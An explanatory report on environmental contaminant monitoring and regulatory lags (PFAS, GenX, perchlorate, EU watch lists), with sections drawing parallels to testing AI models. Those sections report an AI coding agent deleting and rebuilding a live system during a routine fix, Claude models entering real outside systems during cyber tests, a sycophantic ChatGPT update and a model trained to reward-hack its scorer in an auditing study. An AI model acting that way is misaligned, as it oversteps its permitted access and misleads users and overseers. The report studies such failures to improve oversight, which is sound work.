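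Of the 29 PFAS, 23 had no limit even under the 2024 rules. Utilities found three of these often: PFPeA in 19 percent of systems, PFBA in 18 percent and PFHxA in 17 percent. All three are small molecules, with four to six carbon atoms. Utilities found 17 of the 23 in 14 systems or fewer, and four of those 17 in none. PFAS also tend to occur together. Two-thirds of the sampling locations with any PFAS had more than one, and one location had 13.

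Lithium was more widespread than any of these. It exceeded EPA's health reference level of 10 micrograms per liter, a screening value with no legal force, in 2,700 of 10,274 systems, or 26 percent. EPA rounds both the test result and the reference level to one significant digit before comparing them, so a result of 14 rounds to 10 and doesn't count as an exceedance. The share of systems with results above 10 is therefore somewhat higher than 26 percent.

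### What "not detected" means

Utilities had measured PFOA and PFOS once before, in the third round. Compared with the results in EPA's *The Third Unregulated Contaminant Monitoring Rule (UCMR 3) Data Summary* (2024), contamination at first sight appears to have become much more common.

| | Third round, 2013–2015 | Fifth round, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PFOA reporting level | 20 ng/L | 4 ng/L |
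| Systems with PFOA | 117 of 4,920 (2.4%) | 410 of 3,807 (10.8%) |
| PFOS reporting level | 40 ng/L | 4 ng/L |
| Systems with PFOS | 95 of 4,920 (1.9%) | 457 of 3,806 (12.0%) |

The third-round figures count systems with any result at or above the reporting level. The fifth-round figures count large systems whose yearly average was above 4.0 nanograms per liter. Large systems are the fairer comparison, because they made up most of the third round. A system with an average above 4.0 must have had at least one result above 4.0, so the share of large systems with any detection is at least as high as the table shows.

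Between the third and fifth rounds of monitoring, the reporting level for PFOA fell to a fifth of what it had been, and the one for PFOS to a tenth. This could explain why PFOA appears to have become about four and a half times as common, and PFOS about six times. A town whose water has contained a steady 10 nanograms per liter of PFOA since 2010 would have been among the 97.6 percent of systems with no PFOA detected in the third round, but would be over the limit in the fifth. If enough towns are like this one, they account for the whole apparent increase.

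The best way to find out would be to recount the fifth-round results using the old reporting levels. EPA's summary does not do this, although its public data files contain every individual result. A rougher approach is to use the third round to estimate what its laboratories missed. Besides the detections, the third-round summary counts the systems with a result above 70 nanograms per liter: 13 for PFOA and 46 for PFOS. Suppose that the highest result from each system follows a bell curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale, as pollution data often roughly do. Then

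share of systems above concentration c = 1 − Φ(a + b × ln c)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its middle, and the two known points fix the constants a and b. For PFOA, 2.4 percent of systems at 20 nanograms corresponds to 1.98 standard deviations above the middle, and 0.26 percent at 70 corresponds to 2.79. Extending the same line down to 4 nanograms gives 0.94 standard deviations, which means that about 17 percent of systems would already have had a result above 4 in 2013–2015. The same calculation for PFOS gives about 18 percent.

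Both estimates are higher than what the fifth round found, though the measures differ somewhat. So the lower reporting levels could explain all of the apparent rise, and the data are even compatible with a fall. The estimates rely on a long extrapolation, for PFOA from only 13 systems at the upper end, and a different curve would give different numbers. They do show that comparing the two detection rates gives no evidence that contamination grew, but they cannot show that it stayed the same.

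A non-detection depends on the test as well as the water, much as a low score on a capability evaluation depends partly on the evaluation. A non-detection is more reassuring the lower the reporting level is relative to a harmful dose. PFDA, another PFAS, has a reference dose of 2 billionths of a milligram per kilogram of body weight per day. The calculation used earlier for the imaginary solvent gives a health-based concentration of 0.014 nanograms per liter. The reporting level for PFDA was 3 nanograms per liter, more than 200 times higher. Utilities found PFDA in only 14 systems, but levels in the other 10,243 could be well above the health-based concentration and go undetected.

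The third round of monitoring found strontium in all 4,922 systems tested, because strontium occurs naturally in rock and laboratories could detect as little as 0.3 micrograms per liter. Only 286 systems exceeded the reference concentration of 1,500 micrograms per liter.

The sensitivity of a test can also influence the limit itself. EPA sets a limit as close to the level with no known risk as measurement, treatment and cost allow. The limits for PFOA and PFOS are the same as their fifth-round reporting levels. The EU's groundwater standards for pesticides are 0.1 micrograms per liter for each pesticide and 0.5 for all of them together. Lawmakers chose these values in the 1980s, partly because the tests of the time could not measure less. *Directive (EU) 2026/805* (2026) acknowledges that these standards may not protect people or the environment well enough, and requires the European Commission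 to review them.

### The EU watch list for surface water

The EU watch list sets test sensitivity the opposite way. It starts from a concentration thought to be harmless and requires a test that can measure it.

For each substance, toxicologists estimate a predicted no-effect concentration. They usually take the lowest concentration that had an effect on algae, water fleas or fish in the laboratory, or the highest that had none, and divide it by a safety factor of 10 to 1,000. The Commission's watch-list decisions set a maximum detection limit for the test, which should be no higher than the predicted no-effect concentration. If a laboratory meets this requirement and doesn't detect the substance, its concentration is below the level expected to harm aquatic life.

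For ethinylestradiol, the synthetic hormone in many contraceptive pills, the first watch list asked for a detection limit of 0.035 nanograms per liter, which many laboratories struggled to reach. The third US round set a reporting level of 0.9 nanograms per liter for the same hormone, about 26 times higher. That was low enough for EPA, whose reference concentration for people was 35 nanograms per liter, but too high to protect fish, which are far more sensitive to the hormone.

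EU lawmakers created the watch list in 2013, and the Commission published the first one in 2015. It issued updates in 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2025, according to the European Commission's *Surface water*. Member states have had to monitor each substance at least once a year for up to four years. A listed substance must be suspected of posing a significant risk across the EU, with too little monitoring data to tell whether it does.

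The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/439* (2025), which sets the current list, added 6PPD, an antioxidant used in tires, and 6PPD-quinone, the compound it turns into. Water News Europe's *Brussels updates water pollution watch list* also lists the antidepressant fluoxetine, the antibiotic oxytetracycline and the sunscreen ingredient octisalate as additions. The diabetes drug metformin stayed on from the previous list.

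The number of monitoring stations is small. Each country needs one, plus another if it has more than a million inhabitants, plus one for every 60,000 square kilometers and one for every five million people, with the last two rounded to the nearest whole number. Germany needs 1 + 1 + 6 + 17 = 25 stations, and Malta needs one. A network this small may be enough to show that a substance is widespread in European rivers, but it will miss most local hot spots. The US program has about 60,000 results for each PFAS, so customers of a particular utility can learn what is in their water.

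A substance leaves the list when the Commission has enough data to assess its risk, or when it reaches the four-year maximum, as ethinylestradiol did in 2020. Removal does not show whether a substance is safe. The Commission may conclude that there is little risk, or it may propose to make the substance a priority substance, as happened to ethinylestradiol in the 2026 directive.

### What the 2026 directive changes

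Directive 2026/805 took effect in May 2026, and member states have until December 21, 2027 to write it into national law. Its main addition to monitoring is a compulsory watch list for groundwater, which the Commission must publish by June 1, 2028. Until now countries have monitored unregulated substances in groundwater voluntarily. This monitoring found PFAS at more than 70 percent of the measuring points, but it produced no data from countries that chose not to take part.

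| | Surface water | Groundwater |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of entries | 10 | 5 |
| Next list due | May 1, 2028 | June 1, 2028 |
| Updates | Every 3 years | Every 3 years |
| Monitoring period | 24 months | 24 months |
| Minimum sampling | Twice a year in water | Once a year |

For surface water, the directive doubles the minimum sampling frequency. Germany would have to take at least 100 samples for each substance over the two years, which is still not many. An entry can be a group of substances, so the lists can cover more substances than their caps suggest.

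The European Chemicals Agency will advise the Commission on what to list. For each candidate, it must propose a method of analysis and a maximum for the limit of quantification, which is the lowest concentration the test can reliably measure. It will review the results after 24 months and recommend which entries to keep. The Commission can keep a substance on the surface-water list for one more period of up to three years if the risk still cannot be assessed.

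Special rules apply to microplastics and to signs of antimicrobial resistance, such as genes that help bacteria survive antibiotics. The Commission must put both on the watch lists once there are reliable and affordable ways of measuring them, and it has until December 1, 2027 to identify these methods. Neither can stay for a second period unless there is also a reliable way of assessing the risk, and that assessment shows that more data are needed. This seems sensible, because countries could otherwise count plastic particles for years without knowing how much risk they pose.

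The directive requires that monitoring methods not be excessively expensive, which may conflict with the need for very sensitive tests. The Commission must report by November 2027 on options for a joint monitoring facility that countries could choose to use, and by May 2029 on whether producers of listed pollutants could help pay for monitoring. At present the public pays, and companies whose products end up in rivers contribute nothing extra.

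For two years starting in 2030, member states will test surface water for its overall estrogenic effect, alongside the usual tests for individual hormones. Testing for the overall effect can detect substances that nobody has identified.

### What monitoring can and cannot settle

In the Red Book's terms, monitoring contributes to exposure assessment. It shows where a substance occurs, at what concentration, and with which other substances. It can't show whether those concentrations are harmful, even with more samples.

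After three years of sampling, EPA knows that PFPeA is in about a fifth of the water systems tested, but it has no health-based concentration to compare the results with. It also has none for 20 other PFAS from the fifth round. The third round found chromium-6 in 4,401 of 4,919 systems, and there was no reference concentration for it at the time either. The next step for these contaminants, as for chloronitramide, is to study their toxicity.

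When a toxicity value does exist, monitoring can support a decision to regulate or not to regulate. The third round found methyl bromide, a pesticide, in 49 systems, none of them above its reference concentration. It found the solvent 1,1-dichloroethane in 244 systems, only one of which exceeded the strictest reference concentration. EPA decided in 2021 not to regulate either chemical. At the same time, it used third-round data in deciding to regulate PFOA and PFOS. EPA would have struggled to justify any of these decisions if nobody had measured the four chemicals in tap water.

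EPA also used the results before it had made any formal decision. In *PFOA and PFOS Health Advisories*, it listed the water systems where the two chemicals together had exceeded 70 nanograms per liter, its 2016 advisory level. The advisory was not binding, but utilities and states could act on it. Utilities can submit fifth-round results to meet some or all of the initial monitoring requirements under the PFAS limits.

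Monitoring does not always lead to a decision. In the third round, 39 percent of systems had a chlorate result above the reference concentration. Chlorate, a disinfection by-product, still has no national limit.

In Europe, watch-list results helped confirm that several pharmaceuticals pose a risk in surface water, and the 2026 directive made them priority substances. The Commission needs only the approval of a committee of member states to add a substance to the watch list. It wanted similar powers to change the list of regulated pollutants and their standards, but the Parliament and the Council did not agree, according to the European Parliament's *Review of the lists of pollutants affecting surface waters and groundwater*. Each new EU-wide standard must therefore still go through the full legislative process.

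## Finding hazards that are on no list

Most chemical monitoring is targeted, meaning that a laboratory decides in advance which substances to look for and ignores everything else in the sample. The *NORMAN guidance on suspect and non-target screening in environmental monitoring* (Hollender et al., 2023) cites a global inventory of more than 350,000 chemicals and notes that current monitoring can detect only a small set of them. EPA's scheduled monitoring covers at most 30 at a time.

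Longer lists would help, but regulators tend to fill them with chemicals that resemble past problems. *Examining the utility of existing chemical hazard paradigms* (Bowles, 2022) gives the example of PFOS. Chemists knew from DDT and similar pesticides that some pollutants build up in animals' fat, and they screened for this by measuring how readily a chemical moves from water into octanol, an oily alcohol that stands in for fat. This was the wrong test for PFOS, which builds up by binding to proteins instead.

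Water scientists have two ways of looking for hazards that nobody has named. Non-target screening searches a sample for any chemical it may contain. Effect-based monitoring tests what the water does to cells or organisms, whichever chemicals are responsible.

### Non-target screening

In non-target screening, a chemist passes the sample through a column that slows different chemicals by different amounts. A high-resolution mass spectrometer then measures the mass of whatever comes out to about four decimal places, which helps narrow down the chemical formula. Each combination of mass and travel time is called a feature. One sample often has thousands of features, according to Chromatography Online (2025), so much of the work is deciding which to pursue.

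Chemists grade their identifications on a five-level scale. At level 5 they have only an exact mass, and at level 1 they have compared the unknown with a pure sample of the suspected compound. *Non-Targeted PFAS Suspect Screening and Quantification of Drinking Water Samples*, a study of North Carolina's Cape Fear basin, reports 65 features that looked like PFAS under a broad definition. Only five reached level 1, all of them well-known PFAS such as PFOA, and 44 stayed at level 5.

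A "non-target" method can still miss chemicals. To be detected, a chemical has to survive sample preparation, stay in the column long enough to be separated, and pick up an electric charge in the instrument. Lab Manager reports that a University of Amsterdam study found these conditions severely limit what the most common version of the method can detect. Many laboratories would lose chloronitramide during sample preparation, as toxicity researchers probably did.

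Screening also can't reliably measure a substance's concentration unless the chemist has a pure sample of it for comparison, and it does not measure toxicity. The NORMAN guidance offers no standard procedure because techniques and purposes still vary too much. Without a standard procedure, it is hard for a regulator to order thousands of laboratories to do the screening.

Unlike targeted tests, non-targeted tests produce data that chemists can search again later. *Novel PFAS in Alligator Blood Discovered with Non-Targeted Ion Mobility Spectrometry-Mass Spectrometry* reports that after two unfamiliar PFAS were found in alligators, the researchers searched existing data from water samples and found both there too.

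### How chemists found GenX in the Cape Fear River

The Fayetteville Works, a chemical plant DuPont built in the 1970s, is on the Cape Fear River about 80 kilometers upstream of the drinking-water intake for Wilmington, North Carolina. It had been releasing PFAS since 1980. By the early 2010s, DuPont and other manufacturers were phasing out PFOA and similar long-chain PFAS under an agreement with EPA, and outside scientists mostly did not know what was replacing them. Companies had to submit the structures to EPA but could have them treated as confidential business information. Two EPA chemists, Mark Strynar and Andrew Lindstrom, decided to work out the structures from river water instead (Clabby 2017).

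In the summer of 2012 their team took nine samples from the main river, along a stretch running south from Fayetteville. Strynar, Dagnino and colleagues (2015), in *Identification of Novel Perfluoroalkyl Ether Carboxylic Acids (PFECAs) and Sulfonic Acids (PFESAs)*, describe how they got from these samples to a named compound:

1. They concentrated about half a liter of water from each sample and ran it through a high-resolution mass spectrometer. Software picked out the 100 strongest features, and the chemists discarded any that also appeared in blank samples.
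2. They compared neighboring samples. Between two of them, the total concentration of familiar PFAS rose more than a hundredfold, and 77 features appeared only in the downstream sample. Something was entering the river between the two points.
3. They looked for signs of fluorine. A fluorine atom weighs 18.9984 units, slightly less than a whole number, so molecules with many fluorine atoms tend to weigh slightly less than a whole number too. Of the 77 features, 69 did.
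4. They looked for families. Some features differed by exactly 49.9968 units, the mass of one carbon and two fluorine atoms, as would happen if a factory were producing the same molecule in several lengths.

Two of the strongest signals, at about 659 and 681 units, did not fit any likely single molecule. The difference between them matched the swap of a hydrogen ion for a sodium ion, which suggested that molecules were sticking together in pairs inside the instrument. The lighter pair has an exact mass of 658.9427. Subtracting the hydrogen ion and halving the rest gives

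(658.9427 − 1.0073) ÷ 2 = 328.9677

which fits an ion with six carbon, eleven fluorine and three oxygen atoms. An online search for the formula led to a West Virginia document that allowed DuPont to discharge a new compound into the Ohio River. The document gave the compound's registry number, so the chemists could buy a pure sample, and it matched. The compound was the acid form of GenX, DuPont's replacement for PFOA.

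Strynar and colleagues reported twelve new compounds but could confirm only GenX this way. Nobody sold pure samples of most of the others.

In *Legacy and Emerging Perfluoroalkyl Substances Are Important Drinking Water Contaminants*, Sun, Arevalo and colleagues tested water entering Wilmington's drinking-water treatment plant between June and December 2013. GenX averaged 631 nanograms per liter, eight times the average for all the older PFAS they measured combined, and reached about 4,500. In August 2014 they followed the water through the plant and found that treatment removed no measurable amount of GenX.

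Wilmington was also taking part in EPA's third round of monitoring at about this time. That round covered older PFAS but not GenX. It found little of the older PFAS, and Sun and colleagues confirmed that result.

The two papers came out in 2015 and 2016, but according to Hopkins (2018), residents and officials became fully aware of the contamination only after the Wilmington Star News ran a story on June 8, 2017. That month, almost five years after the chemists took their samples, the company agreed to capture the wastewater, and concentrations of GenX and related compounds fell rapidly. North Carolina set a health goal of 140 nanograms per liter for GenX.

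Naming the compound also made it possible to study its toxicity. Jamie DeWitt, a toxicologist at East Carolina University, told Clabby that she would not have tested GenX when she did without the chemists' work. Her 2017 study found that GenX leaves the body sooner than PFOA and may be less potent, though it caused some of the same changes in mice.

GenX was a small part of the contamination. In *Historical Blood Serum Samples from Wilmington, North Carolina*, Cheng, Teagle and colleagues (2025) used newer methods to analyze a sample of Wilmington's treated water from May 2017.

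| Compound | Nanograms per liter, May 2017 |
|---|---|
| Trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) | 108,000 |
| PFMOAA | 38,400 |
| GenX | 288 |
| PFOS | 15.9 |
| PFOA | 12.9 |

GenX made up about 0.2 percent of the measurable PFAS. TFA and PFMOAA made up 95 percent, and the TFA level was almost 50 times a Dutch guideline for drinking water. These two were also the most abundant PFAS in blood that 119 Wilmington adults had given between 2010 and 2016. The study measured exposure and not illness, so it is unclear whether the exposure harmed anyone.

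The two compounds had escaped attention for different reasons. PFMOAA was among the twelve that Strynar and colleagues found, but nobody could measure how much there was without a pure sample. TFA from the river would have been hard to tell from the background, because one of the reference signals used to calibrate their instrument, at 112.9856 units, has the same mass as the TFA ion. Many researchers also assumed that such small molecules leave the body too quickly to matter, but that is less reassuring when people drink them every day.

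### Effect-based monitoring

A common effect-based test uses cells that carry the human estrogen receptor and a gene that makes them glow when something activates the receptor. A technician adds an extract of the water and measures the light. The result is the amount of estradiol, the main natural estrogen, that would produce the same glow.

Chemists can compare this with the effect expected from the known hormones, which they calculate with a potency-weighted sum like the one proposed for PFAS. In an invented example, a river contains 0.2 nanograms per liter of estradiol and 1 nanogram per liter of estrone, which is a tenth as potent. Together they should have the effect of 0.3 nanograms per liter of estradiol. If the cells respond as though there were 0.5, something else accounts for the other 0.2. The test cannot show whether that is one unknown chemical or fifty weak ones acting together,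 but it does measure the mixture's combined effect, which a list of separate concentrations does not.

The European Union's 2026 directive introduces such tests cautiously, with a two-year trial starting in January 2030. Member states must sample at least four times a year at some of the sites where they already measure estradiol, estrone and ethinylestradiol individually. Each country needs at least as many sites as for the watch list. During the trial, countries may not use the results to classify a river as polluted.

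The Commission will then compare the two kinds of results and consider setting an "effect-based trigger value", a level of effect above which harm could occur. That is unlikely before about 2033. But the directive has already changed the legal definition of good chemical status to include these values once they exist. A river could then fail because of its water's effect on cells, even if every listed substance were within its limit. Officials would still have to find the cause before they could tell anyone to stop discharging it.

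An effect-based test detects only the kind of harm it is designed for. Cells that respond to estrogen would not reveal a nerve poison, and a response in cells does not prove that fish are being harmed. In one of Bowles's historical cases, scientists and manufacturers defended DDT and similar pesticides partly on the grounds that they were not very poisonous in the short term, but the pesticides harmed birds' reproduction. In another, chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, were barely toxic, and no test on cells or animals would have revealed the danger.

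Combining the two methods can identify a cause. For years, coho salmon had been dying in creeks around Seattle after heavy rain. In *A ubiquitous tire rubber–derived chemical induces acute mortality in coho salmon*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2021) collected the chemicals that leach from tire particles, separated them into groups, exposed young salmon to each group, and kept dividing the groups that killed the fish. They then used mass spectrometry to identify the remaining chemical as 6PPD-quinone, which is now on the EU watch list.

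### Open-ended testing of AI models

A capability evaluation resembles a targeted chemical test, because someone has to think of the ability before writing an evaluation for it. Open-ended expert testing is closer to non-target screening. Experienced people use a model for hours or weeks without fixed questions and follow up on anything that seems odd.

OpenAI missed such a hazard in April 2025, when it released a ChatGPT update that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that its standard evaluations had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the update. It had no evaluation for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they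 could not yet name or measure the problem, and OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the trial.

Nobody has a complete list of hazards to find, so it is hard to know how many open-ended testing misses. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams to look for anything worrying, without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could only converse with the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not. This was one experiment with one model, but it suggests that outside testers need more access than an ordinary customer has.

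### Studying real use

Hundreds of millions of people use a popular model in ways its testers did not anticipate, and some problems are too rare to appear in a test of a few thousand conversations. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was roughly 1.2 million people a week. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT made anyone's condition worse, and OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to count.

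OpenAI also looked for signs of psychosis, mania and unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot. It then added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future models. Problems found in real use can thus be added to a fixed set of tests, much as the discovery of 6PPD-quinone led to a new entry on the EU watch list. But because the company holds the conversations, outsiders can seldom check its counts or look for problems it has not chosen to study.

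### Learning from incidents

Incident reports describe harm or near misses that have already happened. They can reveal failures that depend on a model's working environment, which laboratory tests tend to simplify. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) cites an outage at Amazon's cloud computing business in December 2025. An AI coding agent assigned a routine bug fix deleted and rebuilt the live system, which put a service out of action for 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access permissions. The agent's behavior and the permissions may both have been at fault, and a test of the agent's programming ability would have revealed neither problem.

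The most serious examples so far came from testing itself. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error gave them internet access. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September that Meta and Google had confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

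The evaluators had been measuring whether the models could break into systems, but not whether a model would stop when the evidence suggested that the target was real. The incidents revealed this omission and a weakness in the testing arrangements. Developers can now test whether a model stops and check for the weakness, for instance by placing realistic clues inside a properly sealed environment and recording what the model does.

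Incidents are poor evidence of how often something happens, because people outside the companies don't know how many test runs took place without trouble or how many similar events went unnoticed. Learning from incidents also means waiting for them to happen, which is tolerable for a contained intrusion but not for a catastrophe.

### Public signals

People outside the AI companies can detect some problems from public information. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 experts in fields such as cybersecurity and open-source intelligence (the analysis of publicly available material) and identified 12 kinds of trace that an AI system operating outside human control might leave. They rate transcripts that users post online among the most useful. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organization, has collected hundreds of incidents from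 such transcripts.

Another sign is a system that does far more than its task requires. A fixed test might record only that the system completed the task, but a user may notice what else it did.

These sources are biased toward what people find striking enough to post, some posts are fabricated, and a model running on a private computer may leave no public trace. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that open sources cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that nobody has validated their methods against a confirmed case. News coverage has similar limits, but in Wilmington a newspaper story achieved in a month what two scientific papers had not. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) draws on OECD research to argue that news coverage can serve as an early warning even though it does not measure how common a harm is.

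### Tools that raise a model's abilities after training

A test result describes a model together with the tools and computing time it had during the test. If any of these improve later, the result can become out of date without any change to the model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, divide such improvements into three kinds:

- Inference gains come from giving a model more computing power while it works on an answer. One technique brought a small, freely downloadable Qwen model level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.
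- Systems gains come from software built around a model, often called a scaffold, which may divide a job into steps, connect the model to tools or coordinate several copies. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with tools for reading and debugging code, and in 2024 it found a software flaw that had been unknown until then.
- Asset gains come from things that the developer does not have, such as classified data or specialized equipment.

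Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that most products built on AI models do not make the models more capable in any way that matters for safety. The exceptions are hard to predict. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming tool, and used it for cyberattacks. Once someone publishes a scaffold's design, others can easily copy it.

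Developers who tracked new tools would know when to repeat an old test. A model that failed a cybersecurity evaluation in January might pass it in June with a better scaffold, and a fixed set of tests run once before release would miss the change. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, instead of trying to find the most it could ever do. Even then, developers cannot test every combination. They would need help from governments to learn what a model can do with classified data, and the results might not apply to anyone else's data.

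## How long binding limits take: PFAS and perchlorate

Chemists found GenX in the Cape Fear River in 2012. EPA set a national limit for it in 2024 and gave utilities until 2029 to comply, but in May 2026 it proposed repealing the limit. If the limit survives, the compliance deadline will come 17 years after the discovery, and the wait for PFOA, the chemical that GenX replaced, will have been four times as long.

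The lag is the time from the first credible warning about a hazard to the date when someone must comply with a binding limit. For a contaminant in American drinking water, it can include seven milestones: a manufacturer learns of a danger, evidence becomes public, EPA lists the substance, utilities measure it, EPA makes a regulatory determination, EPA issues a final rule, and utilities have to comply. The starting date is the hardest to determine, because a single animal study is a warning but seldom a convincing one.

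### PFOA and PFOS, from 1961 to 2029

DuPont began using PFOA in 1951 to make Teflon. In 1961 its chief toxicologist reported enlarged livers in rats given low doses of Teflon materials and advised workers to handle the materials with extreme care, according to company documents that came out decades later in lawsuits. In the 1970s 3M, which made both PFOA and PFOS, found fluorinated chemicals in its workers' blood. In 1984 DuPont found PFOA in tap water near its plant in West Virginia and did not tell the people drinking it.

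Academic researchers reported in 1968 that human blood contained an unexplained form of fluorine, and in 1976 they suggested that it came from a compound like PFOA. But the toxicity studies were in company files. A reasonable date for public evidence is May 2000, when 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS, having told EPA that the chemical was in the general population's blood.

| Milestone | Date | Years since the previous one |
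|---|---|---|
| DuPont finds liver effects in rats | 1961 | |
| 3M announces the end of PFOS production | May 2000 | 39 |
| EPA puts both chemicals on the Contaminant Candidate List | October 2009 | 9.4 |
| Utilities begin monitoring | January 2013 | 3.2 |
| EPA decides to regulate | March 2021 | 8.2 |
| EPA issues the final rule | April 2024 | 3.1 |
| Utilities have to comply | April 2029 | 5.0 |

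The whole lag is about 68 years, or 29 if counted from May 2000. The compliance date is April 26, 2029 (Jones, 2026, *PFAS Regulation Changes Test Water Safety*).

Only the last two intervals have legal deadlines. Once EPA has decided to regulate a contaminant, the Safe Drinking Water Act gives it 24 months to propose a rule and another 18 to finalize it, with a possible nine-month extension. EPA took 38 months for PFOA and PFOS, which was within the limit. Utilities then normally have three years to comply, and EPA can allow two more if they need to build something, as it did here. These two intervals add up to about 8 years, and the earlier ones to about 60. EPA must decide whether to regulate at least five contaminants every five years, but it chooses which ones, so there is no deadline for deciding on any particular chemical.

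### Where the 2024 limits stand

The 2024 rule covers six PFAS. It sets limits of 4 nanograms per liter for PFOA and for PFOS, and 10 each for PFHxS, PFNA and GenX. It also restricts mixtures of those last three with a sixth chemical, PFBS, by means of a hazard index:

hazard index = PFHxS/10 + PFNA/10 + GenX/10 + PFBS/2,000

The concentrations are in nanograms per liter, and the index may not exceed 1. Water with 8 nanograms per liter each of PFHxS and GenX meets both individual limits but fails because its index is 1.6.

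Water utilities and chemical companies challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington in June 2024. After the change of administration, EPA announced in May 2025 that it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS, give utilities until 2031 to meet them, and drop the rule's other limits. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, EPA asked the judges in September 2025 to strike down those other limits, arguing that it had not followed the law's public comment procedures when setting them. The judges refused in January 2026 because the merits were "not so clear as to warrant summary action". In March they also refused to put that part of the case on hold.

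EPA turned to ordinary rulemaking on May 18, 2026, with two proposals. One would rescind the limits for PFHxS, PFNA, GenX and the mixtures. *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026) describes the other, which would let utilities ask for two more years to meet the limits for PFOA and PFOS. EPA reasons that many utilities need the time to collect data, arrange financing, build and test equipment, and find people to run it. Public comment on both proposals closed on July 20, and the judges heard oral argument in the lawsuit on September 18.

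Jones (2026) reports in *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* that neither proposal was final on November 21. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. All of the 2024 limits are therefore still law, but no utility has to meet any of them yet.

### Perchlorate: a decision made, withdrawn and revived

Perchlorate is an ion of one chlorine and four oxygen atoms. Manufacturers use it in rocket fuel, fireworks and flares, and it also forms naturally. It blocks the thyroid gland from taking up iodide, which the gland needs to make its hormones. A shortage of these hormones early in pregnancy can harm the baby's brain development.

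Perchlorate's effect on the thyroid was openly known by the 1950s, when doctors prescribed it to treat overactive thyroids. EPA put it on the first Contaminant Candidate List in 1998. The dates below for the final rule and compliance come from EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulation for Perchlorate* (2026), which is still a proposal.

| Milestone | Date | Years since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
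| EPA lists perchlorate | March 1998 | |
| Utilities begin monitoring | 2001 | 3 |
| EPA decides to regulate | February 2011 | 10 |
| Final rule due | May 2027 | 16.3 |
| Utilities have to comply, as proposed | Mid-2030 | 3 |

A binding limit on perchlorate would come 32 years after EPA listed the chemical. The slowest step is from the decision to regulate to the final rule, which EPA completed quickly for PFOA and PFOS. The law sets a deadline for this step, and the final perchlorate rule was due by August 2014. Even if EPA meets its current deadline of May 2027, the rule will be almost 13 years late.

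The trouble began with the health-based concentration, which depends partly on how much water people drink for their weight.

In 2005 a National Research Council committee recommended a reference dose for perchlorate of 0.7 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per day. The committee started from a study of healthy adults in which 7 micrograms per kilogram per day had no observed effect on iodide uptake, then divided by 10 to protect more sensitive people. In 2008 EPA used the reference dose to calculate a drinking-water level of 15 micrograms per liter for pregnant women. Only 0.8 percent of water systems had any result above that level, and EPA estimated that about 16,000 pregnant women were exposed above it at any one time. EPA provisionally decided not to regulate perchlorate.

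Critics pointed out that infants drink far more for their size. A 70-kilogram adult who drinks two liters a day takes in about 0.03 liters per kilogram, while a formula-fed baby may take in 0.15. With the same reference dose, the safe concentration for the baby is about a fifth as high. EPA then used levels as low as 4 micrograms per liter and concluded that up to 16 million people could be at risk instead of 2 million. In February 2011 it decided to regulate. EPA had changed its view of whom to protect and how to calculate their exposure, though it had learned little new about perchlorate itself.

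The law requires EPA to consult its Science Advisory Board before proposing a limit. In 2013 the board recommended a different approach, a model linking a mother's perchlorate intake to her child's development, because blocked iodide uptake is only a step toward harm. Building the model and putting it through two peer reviews took until 2018.

NRDC had sued over the missed deadline, and EPA agreed to a court-supervised timetable. In 2019 EPA proposed a limit of 56 micrograms per liter, which corresponded to an average loss of two IQ points among the children of the most vulnerable mothers. The alternatives were 18, which corresponded to a loss of one point, and 90, which corresponded to three. EPA also asked in the proposal whether it should regulate perchlorate at all, and in July 2020 it withdrew its 2011 decision to regulate. It now estimated that at most 0.03 percent of water systems,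 or roughly 20 nationwide, had levels above 18 micrograms per liter.

NRDC sued again, and in May 2023 the appeals court restored the decision to regulate. Under the act, EPA "shall publish" a regulation for each contaminant it decides to regulate. Two of the three judges concluded that new science could change the limit but not cancel it. The third thought EPA could reverse its decision if the evidence changed.

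EPA is now proposing a perchlorate rule that it thinks it should not have to issue. The health goal is 20 micrograms per liter, which guards against a loss of one IQ point, and EPA is considering binding limits of 20, 40 or 80. The goal was 56 in the 2019 proposal and fell mostly because EPA chose to prevent a loss of one point instead of two. The estimated level for a one-point loss changed little, from 18 micrograms in 2019 to 20 now.

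The court's ruling may slow future cases. EPA used to assume it could withdraw a determination to regulate if later analysis didn't support it. It now says it will "need to be more certain" of the benefits before deciding to regulate, and will do some of the benefit analysis beforehand. Because EPA can't reverse a determination, it has a reason to delay making one, and it faces no deadline for any particular chemical before that point.

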